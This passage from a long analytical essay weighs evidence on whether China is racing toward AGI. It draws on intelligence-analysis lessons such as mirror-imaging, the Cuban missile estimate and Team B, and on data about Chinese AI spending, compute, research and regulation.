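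In September 2026 an article in The Wire China called the two models a shock to anyone who thought Chinese laboratories weren't aiming for the frontier. It traced the mistake to analysts who took Beijing's emphasis on deployment as a sign that China isn't "AGI-pilled". This is a fair criticism of anyone who inferred the companies' ambitions from the state's. But it doesn't refute Chan, who had written at length about the founders' ambitions, or Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, who had written in The Wire China a year earlier that Chinese models matched Western frontier performance. They claimed that top leaders hadn't made AGI a national priority, and a private company is about as likely to produce a good model whether or not that is true.

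Moonshot released K3 as Xi was speaking in Shanghai. In DigiChina's forum on the speech, the editors thought the timing looked coordinated. It may have been, but a company can easily time a launch to please the government, and the date doesn't show who decided what the company should build.

### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The most consequential hawkish reading so far came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Its November 2024 report proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI, which it defined as a system at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. The programme would have given leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies long government contracts, with the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed.

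Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. Garrison Lovely found nothing in the Commission's report to support that claim. The report documents Chinese state support for AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and batteries, which shows that Beijing wants to lead in several technologies. To show that China is pursuing AGI as the Commission defined it, the report would also need evidence that someone with authority in China wants a machine that outperforms people at everything. Eddie Wu may want such a machine, but he has no say over national policy.

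The recommendation doesn't strictly depend on Helberg's claim. A commissioner could want the United States to get AGI first even if China hasn't started, believing that whoever gets it first will gain a great advantage. But then the argument would concern American interests, and the Commission couldn't justify the cost and danger of a race by claiming that China was already in one.

### Where the readings part

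ChinaTalk's debate illustrates the disagreement well because the Believer and the Skeptic argue over the same facts. The Believer adds up the signals. The Skeptic finds an ordinary explanation for each one separately, which can make the total seem weaker than it is. Suppose each of six signals is 1.3 times as likely if China is racing as if it isn't. Each is weak evidence alone, but if they were independent, together they would move an analyst from even odds to about 4.8 to 1 (1.3⁶), or 83%. They aren't independent, though. The Politburo's phrase and the 2023 city plans both followed ChatGPT, while Liang's meetings and Alibaba's big investment followed DeepSeek's success. If the six are worth only three independent signals, the probability is about 69%.

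ChinaTalk's verdict for the Skeptic also depends on a strict definition of "AGI-pilled". Someone who is AGI-pilled must expect AI to surpass people in essentially every cognitive field within years, not decades, and think this justifies huge investment. A government that expected AGI in 2045 and was preparing for it would count in the Skeptic's favor, although many hawks would see it as proof that they were right.

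The Jamestown Foundation and Chan make different choices at four steps.

| Step | Jamestown Foundation | Chan |
|---|---|---|
| Who stands for China | Party, ministries, cities and companies as one system | The central government, with companies considered separately |
| What counts as AGI | Agents, large models and embodied systems as well as human-level AI | Human-level AI that would transform society |
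| A brief mention | A stage in a growing commitment | A sign of low priority |
| No mention | The goal is implied | The government isn't focused on it |

Analysts' treatment of silence is the easiest to check. Xi led Politburo sessions on AI in 2018 and 2025 and, as far as the published accounts show, didn't mention AGI at either. The Jamestown article calls his position in 2025 a "tacit endorsement" of AGI as an attainable goal. But if a mention of AGI would have been evidence that Beijing was pursuing it, the lack of one must be evidence against, even if only weak, so an analyst who counts both as support is assuming the conclusion.

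Chan's reading of official texts that mention 通用人工智能 has a similar problem. He first argues that the term seems to mean general-purpose AI, so the texts don't show an interest in AGI. Later, to answer the suspicion that Beijing is hiding an AGI programme, he cites some of the same texts as proof that officials discuss AGI openly. The texts can't support both arguments, because the second requires the term to mean AGI.

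Even careful readers can disagree if they start from different beliefs. Suppose two analysts agree that the clause in the Five-Year Plan is twice as likely to appear if China is racing as if it is not. Before reading the plan, one put the probability of a race at 20% and the other at 80%. After reading it, they should be at 33% and 89%. Both have responded correctly to the evidence, but they still differ by 56 percentage points.

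Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which actor each claim is about, because the facts each side cites are compatible. Founders can pursue AGI while the government mostly wants useful products, and the government can fund some AGI research without making it a priority. The Jamestown article says that diffusion and frontier research support each other, and Chan accepts that state-run laboratories are working on AGI.

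Analysts still disagree about whether the state is directing companies towards AGI. The Jamestown Foundation thinks it is. Charles Sun, a contributor to DigiChina's forum on the Five-Year Plan, thinks the state sets subsidies and purchasing rules and leaves companies to decide which models to build. The two accounts predict much the same behaviour when AGI and AI adoption require the same chips and engineers and there are enough for both. They differ when Beijing has to give something up, for example if the fastest route to AGI required foreign chips but the government also wanted companies to buy Chinese ones.

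## Mirror-imaging and other errors on the analyst's side

No public record shows China's leaders deciding whether to pursue AGI, so hawks and doves both have to infer what those leaders intend. An American analyst who knows little about their thinking may be tempted to assume that China will act as the United States would in the same circumstances. Heuer (1999) calls this mirror-imaging in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book based largely on articles he wrote for CIA analysts.

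Mirror-imaging can start from a sound observation. An analyst learns that Chinese companies want more advanced chips than they can get, but not why. American companies that buy chips in bulk say they are building AGI, so he assumes the Chinese companies want to build it too. He soon comes to think of this guess as a fact about China, and reads an ambiguous clause in a government plan as confirmation. Heuer writes that analysts "form a picture first and then select the pieces to fit".

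Mirror-imaging can also make another country look less ambitious than it is. In 1977 American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew the country least, dismissed it, reasoning that South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be useful. South Africa later built six nuclear weapons. In 1998 the agencies failed to predict India's nuclear tests, although the party that had just taken power had promised in its manifesto to add nuclear weapons to the country's arsenal. Admiral David Jeremiah, who reviewed the failure, blamed an "everybody-thinks-like-us mind-set".

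### The missiles in Cuba

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union shipped large quantities of arms to Cuba. CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), an estimate dated 19 September, judged that Moscow mainly wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attempt to overthrow it. The estimate said that medium-range missiles would give the Soviets a considerable military advantage, but that stationing them in Cuba would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date". On 14 October an American spy plane photographed medium-range missile sites in Cuba.

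Sherman Kent, who ran the office that produced the estimate, defended it two years later in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964), denying that his staff had ignored evidence. The CIA's inspector general reviewed six months of reports from observers in Cuba, more than a thousand in all, and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have raised the alarm, but none of those had arrived by 19 September.

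Without direct evidence, his staff reasoned from what they knew. Soviet leaders had been cautious in earlier crises, and Americans were furious about a Communist government in Cuba. The staff assumed that the Soviets knew how Americans felt and so wouldn't take such a risk there. Nobody seems to have checked whether Moscow did know. *The Perils of Analysis* (Smith 2007) describes the decision-maker they had in mind as "a Russian-speaking Western rational actor" who understood American public opinion.

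Kent's staff were largely right about Khrushchev's motive and had not assumed that he shared American goals. According to Smith, who draws on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Khrushchev did fear an American invasion of Cuba. He expected that the United States wouldn't dare to act once the missiles were operational. Kent admits that his staff never reasoned that long-range missiles would deter the Americans even better and that Moscow could still call them defensive. An analyst could make the same mistake about China by correctly concluding that its leaders want security from American pressure, then assuming he also knows how they would seek it.

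Even in 1964, Kent may have misread Khrushchev. He suggested that the Soviets had concluded from the Bay of Pigs, the Berlin Wall and Laos that American resolve was weakening. Smith says Khrushchev saw the United States as aggressive rather than weak.

Some people questioned the estimate at the time. John McCone, the CIA's director, had told senior officials on 10 August that he thought the Soviets would install offensive missiles. *Telegram 25591 to McCone, September 20*, a cable from his exchange with headquarters published by the State Department, argued that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets something to trade in other disputes, so Moscow "might take an unexpected risk".

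Kent's fair reply to his critics was that assuming a foreign leader is sane, well informed and advised by others had produced correct estimates in hundreds of cases. Governments investigate the failures and rarely the successes, so the famous cases are mostly failures and make the method look worse than it is. But an analyst making an estimate can't tell whether the assumption will fail this time. Heuer accepts mirror-imaging only as a last resort, and even then with little confidence in the result.

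### Team B

In 1976 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board persuaded the CIA to let a group of outsiders, known as Team B, reassess the evidence on Soviet nuclear strategy. The historian Richard Pipes led the team, and its advisers included Paul Nitze and Paul Wolfowitz. The team had at most twelve weeks. Its report, CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that the organizers picked people who already took a "more somber view" of the Soviet threat.

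Team B called mirror-imaging perhaps the most serious cause of error in the official estimates. Americans thought a nuclear war would be suicide for both sides, so the CIA's analysts assumed Soviet leaders thought so too and wanted only enough weapons to deter an attack. They also treated Soviet arms programmes as mainly a response to American ones. Team B argued that Moscow was pursuing superiority for its own reasons, believed it could fight and win a nuclear war, and ultimately sought "global Soviet hegemony".

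The CIA's internal review, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), upheld much of Team B's criticism. The estimators had expected the Soviets to settle for rough parity in missiles, although Soviet military writings available at the time suggested they wanted more. But the reviewers found that Team B's account of Soviet aims was "asserted, not documented".

After the Cold War, Hines, Mishulovich and Shull interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers for the Pentagon study *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). One general recalled a 1972 exercise in which the leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. Asked to push a button, Brezhnev "trembled" and wanted his defence minister to confirm that it was only an exercise. The National Security Archive published the interviews in *Previously Classified Interviews with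 Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009), which says the study found that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred from using nuclear weapons.

The interviews don't vindicate the CIA's old assumptions either. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, finds that Soviet officers preferred to strike first if war was coming, while being deeply pessimistic about what would be left afterwards. He also attributes the size of the Soviet arsenal largely to causes inside the Soviet system. Team B was therefore right that the build-up wasn't mainly a reaction to American programmes, but wrong to infer from this that the leaders expected to win a nuclear war. (Former officials have reason to present themselves as defensive, though an admitted preference for striking first is hardly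 flattering.)

The Soviet case shows that domestic pressures can lead a country to build far more than it needs, without much regard for what its rival does. Competition among Chinese provinces to build data centres could have a similar effect. The claim that "China races regardless of US conduct" could therefore be true because of domestic pressures, even though it sounds like a claim about ambition.

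Team B also shows that a successful charge of mirror-imaging doesn't validate the accuser's own view. Showing that an opponent has projected his own ideas onto another country only removes his reason for believing something, and Team B replaced the view it criticized with one that later evidence mostly contradicts. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), which reprints parts of the Team B report, says that the errors the report identified still distort American assessments of adversaries, which may well be so.

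### Projecting the finish line, and ruling it out

Hawks are most often accused of projecting onto Beijing the idea that AGI is a finish line. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three beliefs that spread among American officials after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. A government that believed all three would have a strong reason to race. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would wake up to AGI, assuming that Chinese leaders would view it as he did once they paid attention.

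There is decent evidence that Chinese leaders mostly don't see AI as a race to AGI with a single winner. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, which spread over decades and had no single winner. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Party asks what a technology can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years. Graham Webster of Stanford said that he doesn't find the American story of one laboratory carrying humanity into a new era in most Chinese discussion. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* says that the AI+ policy doesn't mention competition or the United States, and that Americans judge China by American measures, such as benchmark scores, data centre size and the date of AGI.

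Graylin argues that the AI race has no finish line, and points out that America's nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. He may be right about AGI, but his argument is evidence about Beijing's intentions only if Chinese leaders agree with him. A dove who rejects the idea of a decisive lead, and assumes for that reason that Chinese leaders reject it too, is also mirror-imaging.

Other doves treat China as so practical that it could never adopt the American idea. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power and AGI wouldn't make sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer chips and less capital than American ones. That is a good reason to expect them not to make the bet, but it doesn't rule it out. American analysts had also decided that a nuclear bomb made no sense for South Africa, which went on to build several.

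China's leaders have accepted heavy economic costs for security or standing, so their record doesn't support the assumption that they always choose the practical course. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, a few years after a catastrophic famine. In April 2025, according to Scobell and He, the US government expected tariffs of 125% to make a country so dependent on exports give in. China responded with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, because yielding would have made the Party look weak at home. Neither episode shows that China's leaders want AGI.

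There is also direct evidence that the American idea has reached China. Much like their American counterparts, the heads of Moonshot and Zhipu want AGI and expect to reach it by scaling up language models. American Affairs warns against assuming that the Chinese "think and behave just like us", but it cites new reasons to believe that Party officials take superintelligence seriously. It concludes that the central government hasn't settled on any one approach. This conclusion fits the evidence better than the view that Beijing shares Washington's idea of a finish line or the view that it never could.

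### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Different parts of one government can also reach different conclusions because they look at different evidence. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo studied how Britain judged Nazi Germany in the 1930s and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union in 1977–1980 and 1985–1988. She found that leaders rely heavily on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meetings, while intelligence services rely more on military capabilities, which they have the staff and expertise to measure. She tests the finding about intelligence services against the official estimates of the Carter years in *The US Intelligence Community's Assessments of Soviet Intentions*.

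Neville Chamberlain left his first meeting with Hitler in 1938 believing that Hitler would keep his word, while British intelligence was watching German rearmament. Carter said that the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan had changed his opinion of Soviet goals more than anything else during his time in office. Reagan came to trust Gorbachev over a series of summits, while American intelligence was still judging Moscow mainly by its weapons. These cases don't show that either kind of evidence is always better, since Chamberlain's impression was disastrously wrong and Reagan's was broadly right.

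If the pattern holds for AI, Trump will judge China's intentions largely by his meetings with Xi, and the agencies will judge them by chips, data centres and models. Trump and the agencies could disagree sharply even if both are careful. Xi has an incentive to be reassuring in person, and chip counts mostly show what China can do rather than what it intends.

### Who gains from a race, and who gains from its absence

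According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organization needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Transformer gives this and many similar examples. Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate in 2018 that restricting American companies would let Chinese ones get ahead. Scale AI and Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests, said it would let China take the lead.

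Agencies also gain. The Pentagon's request for AI money rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while its leaders and suppliers regularly cited China. "There's an open secret in DC," said Samm Sacks of New America, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

Other companies profit from a milder account of China's intentions. Nvidia, which wants to sell more chips to China, calls export controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. That argument is easier to make if China isn't close to building a decisive weapon. Researchers who want a slowdown or a treaty have a similar interest, because their proposals look more practical if China isn't racing. Graylin says the loudest believers in a decisive AGI advantage are AI laboratories and investors who want government money and light regulation, but he spent his own career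 in business with China.

Funding is a poor guide to an organization's conclusions. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded CSET and RAND. Those two organizations appear to have influenced the Biden administration's efforts to contain China. Motives are hard to prove even with access to the files. Team B suspected the CIA's estimators of playing down the Soviet build-up to protect détente. The CIA reviewers found the same errors but thought a short-sighted focus on the next few years explained them just as well.

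Analysts should give little weight to a claim that an interested party has reason to make whether or not it is true. Altman had such a reason to describe a Chinese AGI project, so his statement was weak evidence that one existed. It wasn't evidence that no project existed either, so an official who wanted to know still had to investigate.

Shared authorship is easier to check than motive. The Transformer article is based largely on a paper its author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-wrote the Wire China article arguing that China isn't racing to AGI. The Transformer article also quotes Chan in support, so a reader who has already counted Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh shouldn't count it as a third independent opinion.

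### How Beijing reads Washington

Chinese analysts make similar errors. Scobell and He say Beijing infers American intentions from American capabilities, including military power, alliances and cultural influence, and concludes that Washington wants to break up China and end Communist Party rule. They think both governments are bad at seeing the world as the other does, and that China's is somewhat worse. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, 87.5% of Chinese respondents said the United States aimed to contain China's development, although about 80% had neutral or positive views of American citizens.

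Chinese officials' belief that the United States wants to contain China has some basis, since Washington does restrict China's access to chips. But officials who already expect containment won't easily distinguish a control meant to keep China poor from one meant to buy time for safety research. The White House's AI Action Plan, published just as the 2025 World AI Conference was meeting in Shanghai, made this harder by opening with a line about a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant at the conference told Samm Sacks that the line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

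The Soviet interviews contain a similar misreading. Hines and colleagues interviewed Surikov, who believed that American strategy was to strike first in a crisis, and Korobushin, who said that nobody on the Soviet side would have struck first. Yet Team B had told Washington that Moscow would be ready to strike first if war seemed imminent.

For AI, this means China could race in response to an American effort that Chinese officials have mainly imagined. It could also miss real American restraint, or mistake it for a trick. Anyone predicting how Beijing would react to a change in American policy has to estimate what Beijing would believe about that change, the step Kent's staff took for granted in 1962.

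### Remedies, and how well they work

The oldest remedy is to put oneself in the other side's place. Kent calls this the first rule of estimating, but his staff tried it and still got Khrushchev wrong. Heuer thinks that imagining another leader's reaction isn't enough, and that several analysts have to take different roles and play the situation out against each other. He says this can be done in a day.

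Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested this difference in *Role Thinking* (2011). They gave participants disguised descriptions of nine real conflicts and asked them to choose each outcome from a short list. People who thought hard about each side's viewpoint were right just over 30% of the time, barely better than the 28% expected from guessing, while groups who acted out the roles were right about 60% of the time. The result supports Heuer, though most of the conflicts were very different from a Politburo decision about AI.

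Role-playing also needs players who resemble the people they represent. Kent recalled an intelligence service that hired former Communists for a mock Kremlin staff. They produced "impeccable Marxist solutions" that Stalin or Khrushchev would have ignored. A mock Politburo of Washington AI researchers would probably discuss AGI far more than the real one does.

Red teams, groups assigned to attack a prevailing view or to play the enemy, have a mixed record in these cases. Team B found real faults in the official estimates, but its organizers had chosen its members for their opinions and asked whether a good case could be made for a greater threat. They set up no group to look for a smaller one. Podvig (2008) says in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that Team B's conclusions later influenced official estimates, so the exercise probably replaced some errors with others. The Senate Select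 Committee on Intelligence assessed the procedure in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability*, but deliberately didn't judge which team was right. A fairer exercise on China would assign one team the hawkish case and another the dovish case, and give both the same documents and deadline.

A cheaper step is to find the assumption that matters most and vary it. Take an analyst who thinks there is a 90% chance that China is racing if its leaders see AGI as a finish line, and a 10% chance if they don't. If he takes it for granted that they do, his answer is 90%. If he puts the chance that they do at 40%, it falls to 42%:

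0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

On these invented figures, the analyst should spend his time looking for evidence of how China's leaders think about AGI, which would help him more than further reports on Chinese chip purchases.

Analysts can also write down in advance what would change their minds. Heuer warns that someone who can't think of anything may be too entrenched to notice contrary evidence. Team B was close to this position, because it took bold Soviet behaviour as a sign of expansionism and explained cautious behaviour as patience until the balance of power improved. Chan did better by naming three developments that would make him reconsider, which readers could check within months.

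The list should allow for weak evidence that accumulates. Kent's office reopened an estimate only when new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant change. He thought the reports that arrived before 14 October justified softening the wording at most, so the estimate stood until the photographs came in. A similar rule for China would risk missing accumulated evidence, as the ChinaTalk Skeptic does by explaining away each signal separately.

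## What Chinese spending, computing power and regulation show

Behaviour is usually better evidence of intent than words because it uses money, chips and people that could have gone elsewhere. Alibaba can promise AGI without spending anything, but if it spends 50 billion yuan on one project, it can't spend that money on another. Behaviour can still mislead, because the same data centre can train a frontier model or run a shopping assistant, and a company that can't get the chips it wants may appear not to want them.

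The three hypotheses make different predictions about five kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | China races regardless | China races in response | China is not racing for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | High whatever Washington does, with little regard for returns | Jumps after American moves | Follows customers and expected profits |
| Clusters | A few huge training sites, planned early | The same, begun after American moves | Many sites, mostly running finished models |
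| Research | Top scientists moved to frontier work early | The same shift, but later | Broad, with applications dominant |
| Organisation | One programme with power over chips and staff | The same, set up to match an American one | Competing companies and scattered subsidies |
| Release rules | Exemptions for frontier laboratories | Exemptions when the Americans pull ahead | Reviews apply to everyone |

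The two kinds of race differ mainly in timing, so figures for a single year mostly bear on whether China is racing at all.

### Spending

In early 2025 the Believer in ChinaTalk's debate relied heavily on two announcements. Alibaba had committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to cloud and AI infrastructure, more than all its capital spending from 2015 to 2024, and the Bank of China had promised a trillion yuan in financing over five years. The Skeptic pointed out that Alibaba's commitment came to $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024 alone. The Bank of China's money would fund robotics, new materials and biomanufacturing as well as AI.

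Alibaba has since spent faster than it promised. Its capital expenditure was 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026 (The Straits Times, *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion*, 2026). It spent 67.7 billion in the June quarter. In the September quarter it spent 50.5 billion (The Straits Times, *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*). The total for the eighteen months is 244 billion yuan, or 64% of what it promised to spend over three years, though not all of it went on AI. In May Eddie Wu told analysts that the company would probably exceed its spending target (Deng, 2026).

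The Bank of China's trillion yuan was worth about $140 billion. The rating agency Moody's expects China's leading technology companies to spend that much in 2026 alone, up from $65 billion in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*. Moody's expected six American companies to spend more than $785 billion that year. UDN's *科技巨擘AI支出明年衝破1兆美元！穆迪示警貸款機構風險升高* reports that by late November Moody's had raised its American estimate to about $800 billion and expected over $1 trillion in 2027.

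A ratio of nearly six to one overstates the difference in effort, because land, labour and construction are cheaper in China and local governments add subsidies and tax breaks. At the end of 2025, American data centres had a capacity of 52 gigawatts and Chinese ones 28, a ratio of less than two to one. However, these figures cover data centres of every kind, and the Chinese ones generally have weaker chips.

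The companies are making some sacrifices for AI. Alibaba's profit fell by more than three quarters in the June quarter, and Wu has said AI growth comes before short-term profit, according to Mint's *Alibaba’s profit dives 75% after amping up AI spending, shares fell 3%*. In the September quarter, Alibaba's capital spending was about 19% of revenue, and its free cash flow was negative 34.5 billion yuan. The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending* describes a smaller fall in profit at ByteDance.

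But a company that expected to sell a lot of cloud computing would accept the same losses. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud services rose 53% in the September quarter, and Wu wants cloud and AI revenue to reach $100 billion within five years. His finance chief, Toby Xu, promised "disciplined investments" and a return to positive cash flow, according to Asianet Newsable's *BABA Stock Edges Lower Premarket After Q2 Earnings*. Xu had reason to reassure investors, since the shares had fallen about 40% during the year, but a company racing at any cost would struggle to keep that promise.

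Investment is also shifting towards AI across the economy. The Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2026), reports that total investment in China fell in January–July while investment in frontier technologies and microchips rose sharply. This could reflect official priorities, or businesses with weak prospects elsewhere moving into a growing sector. Most of these figures describe companies rather than the state. The clearest state commitment in ChinaTalk's debate, the $47 billion third round of the national chip fund, would make sense whether the government wanted AGI, better missiles or fewer imports.

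### Computing clusters

A cluster is a large number of chips wired together so they can work on one model. The scattered sites that the Skeptic described in early 2025 have grown. By the end of September 2026, China had 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each, and its total AI computing power had risen 146% in a year, according to an official's figures in 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026). He did not say how many sites, if any, have close to 100,000 chips. Chinese chips also do less work than the same number of Nvidia's best.

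Outside analysts therefore count in H100-equivalents, units of computing power equal to one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had 2.8 million in spring 2026, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, or about 14% of the world's supply. By October, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, was estimating 4.6 million, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The institute estimates that the United States has about sixteen times as much computing power for training as China.

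A cluster of 100,000 H100s would take less than 4% of even ChinaTalk's total. Beijing could probably assemble one if it were prepared to take chips from their owners, so the distribution of chips is better evidence of its priorities than the total. On public figures, that distribution still looks more like provinces and companies building for themselves than a national sprint. Practical obstacles partly explain this. Huawei and Nvidia chips work poorly together in one cluster, chips rented in Malaysian data centres have to stay there, and smuggled chips attract less attention in small lots.

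The same official expects 85% of China's AI computing to go to inference, the running of finished models, by 2030. This forecast fits a policy of diffusion, but it is weaker evidence of one than it would have been a few years ago, because laboratories now improve their models partly by running them on huge numbers of problems and training on the results.

The quality of Chinese models is a poor measure of effort. *Two Loops* (2026), from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), finds that the gap with the best American models narrowed dramatically in 2025 and that most leading Chinese laboratories release their models openly. In congressional testimony in April 2026, Chan put the lag at "several months or more". The Institute for Progress estimates 6.5 months. According to its analysis, as summarized in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), a sixteenfold disadvantage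 in training compute should put Chinese companies about 13 months behind, but they make up half of that lag by distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. China has rejected American accusations of malicious distillation. If the institute is right, Chinese companies can stay about half a year behind with far less than an American level of effort, so the size of the gap doesn't show that anyone in Beijing has ordered a race.

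### Inferring intent from research papers

CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), by Hannas, Chang and two colleagues, is the most careful attempt to infer Chinese intentions from research. It examines whether Chinese scientists who said they were working towards AGI were really doing so.

The researchers began with abilities that AI systems then lacked, such as common sense, learning from a few examples and remembering past events, and sorted these into twelve topics. They searched databases in both languages for papers from 2018 to 2022, had an expert pick out the interesting ones, and then looked for more work by the same authors. They discarded thousands of papers on driverless cars, drones, face recognition and other routine applications, leaving 850.

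Chinese scientists had published on all twelve topics. The papers had more than 2,000 authors, and most of the leading institutions were in Beijing. Sixty-one papers discussed AGI without tackling any of the specific problems. CSET concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI "are genuine and must be taken seriously".

The study is good evidence that Chinese scientists do more than talk about AGI, but much weaker evidence that the state has decided to race to build it. Hannas and his colleagues selected papers for their relevance to AGI, so the sample can't show what share of Chinese research is relevant to it. They also didn't run the same search on another country. A search of British or Japanese research would also find work on vision, robotics and reinforcement learning, because all three have ordinary uses, such as improving warehouse robots. If countries without an AGI programme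 produced about as many such papers for their size, the likelihood ratio would be close to 1, and the papers would be almost no evidence of a decision to race.

CSET's one-page summary goes further than the study, describing the move towards broadly capable AI as "a matter of state policy" and Chinese scholars as working "under a mandate". The main support for this is the 2017 national plan and grant categories at the national science foundation. The plan uses 通用人工智能 only once, in a list of research topics, and the foundation funds research in most fields. Scientists also have their own reasons to publish. Plaintext Group's *Understanding Chinese Tech in AI Research* notes that the 2017 plan treats the number of papers as a measure of progress and that Chinese researchers advertise their publications as accomplishments.

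The study also probably overstates the share of papers from five Beijing institutions, which CSET puts at about 70% of the total, or 587 papers. That number is the sum of the five institutions' separate totals (153 + 152 + 139 + 104 + 39), so a paper with authors at both Peking University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence counts twice. Since CSET describes those two as closely integrated, the true share is probably well below 70%.

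The study provides slight evidence against the idea that American pressure started this work. The 352 papers on brain-inspired AI in an earlier CSET sample were published in 2016 on average, six years before the chip controls. These dates would help distinguish between the two kinds of race only if the papers showed a race at all.

More recent publication totals don't help much. Heffernan's compilation has China leading the world in AI publications and citations in 2026, but it doesn't separate work on AGI from other AI research. CSET also treated large language models as a side issue, though most Chinese companies aiming for AGI have since pursued it through these models.

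A government racing to build advanced AI might even publish less. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing. If the best-known authors in CSET's sample stopped publishing, that could be a stronger sign of a race than another 850 papers would be.

### A central project

ChinaTalk found no centralized push for AGI in early 2025. Xi had spoken of mobilizing the country in the style of "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that produced China's first nuclear weapons and satellite, but had not applied the idea to AGI.

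The state coordinates infrastructure. 24 Chasa reports that it is building eight national computing hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three regions that plan computing and energy together. These give many companies somewhere to put their chips, but they aren't a single programme with a single goal. The state also supports the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, whose stated aim is AGI. In October 2022 the institute became host to China's only national key laboratory in the field, but it ranked just ninth in CSET's count of papers. Meanwhile, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the start-ups buy their own chips and compete for the same customers.

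The lack of a central project is evidence that China isn't racing, but it isn't conclusive, since American companies are racing hard without one. It is stronger evidence for China than it would be for the United States. Each of the largest American companies can afford enormous clusters of its own, while Chinese companies have far fewer chips between them, so a Chinese government in a hurry would gain more by pooling them. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a racing government would have set up a visible central project by now, and a 5% chance that a government that wasn't racing would have. An analyst who started at even odds and found no project should lower the probability of a race to about 39%.

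### Rules that slow releases

Baidu's chatbot ERNIE is the standard example of Chinese caution. Baidu demonstrated it in March 2023 but couldn't open it to the general public until the end of August, after the Cyberspace Administration had finished its rules for generative AI and approved the product. The Skeptic adds that licensing takes several months for some companies, and infers that the government will give up speed for control and social stability.

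China's regulators were willing to delay chatbot releases. In 2023, when ChatGPT was dominating the news, they made Baidu, one of China's leading AI companies, wait nearly half a year for permission to release its chatbot, which a government desperate for a visible win would probably not have done. But the rules apply to services for the public in China and exempt research and development that a company keeps in-house, so Baidu was free to train its next model while it waited. The regulators' main worry was also what a chatbot might tell citizens about politics, and a government could censor chatbots for that reason while racing to build AGI.

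The delay looks less remarkable when compared with an American one. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after more than six months of testing and adjustment, and few people concluded that OpenAI wasn't competing. Part of Baidu's wait was also specific to 2023, when China was still writing the rules. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 and soon made the model available for anyone to download, so licensing evidently doesn't keep strong Chinese models off the market for long.

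Rules that delayed or blocked training would be much better evidence. If Beijing required every company to get approval before training a model above a certain size, and refused some applications, it would be giving up progress at the frontier. Exempting one or two favoured laboratories would suggest that it was unwilling to do so.

### Hidden chips, uncertain plans and double counting

Nobody outside China, and possibly nobody inside it, knows how many AI chips the country has. ChinaTalk estimates about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. The gap between the low and high figures is enough for thirty clusters of 100,000, although sites that large would be hard to hide. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing Chinese AI services need, also came to about 2.8 million. This supports the first estimate, but the second method involved more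 guesswork, as its author admits.

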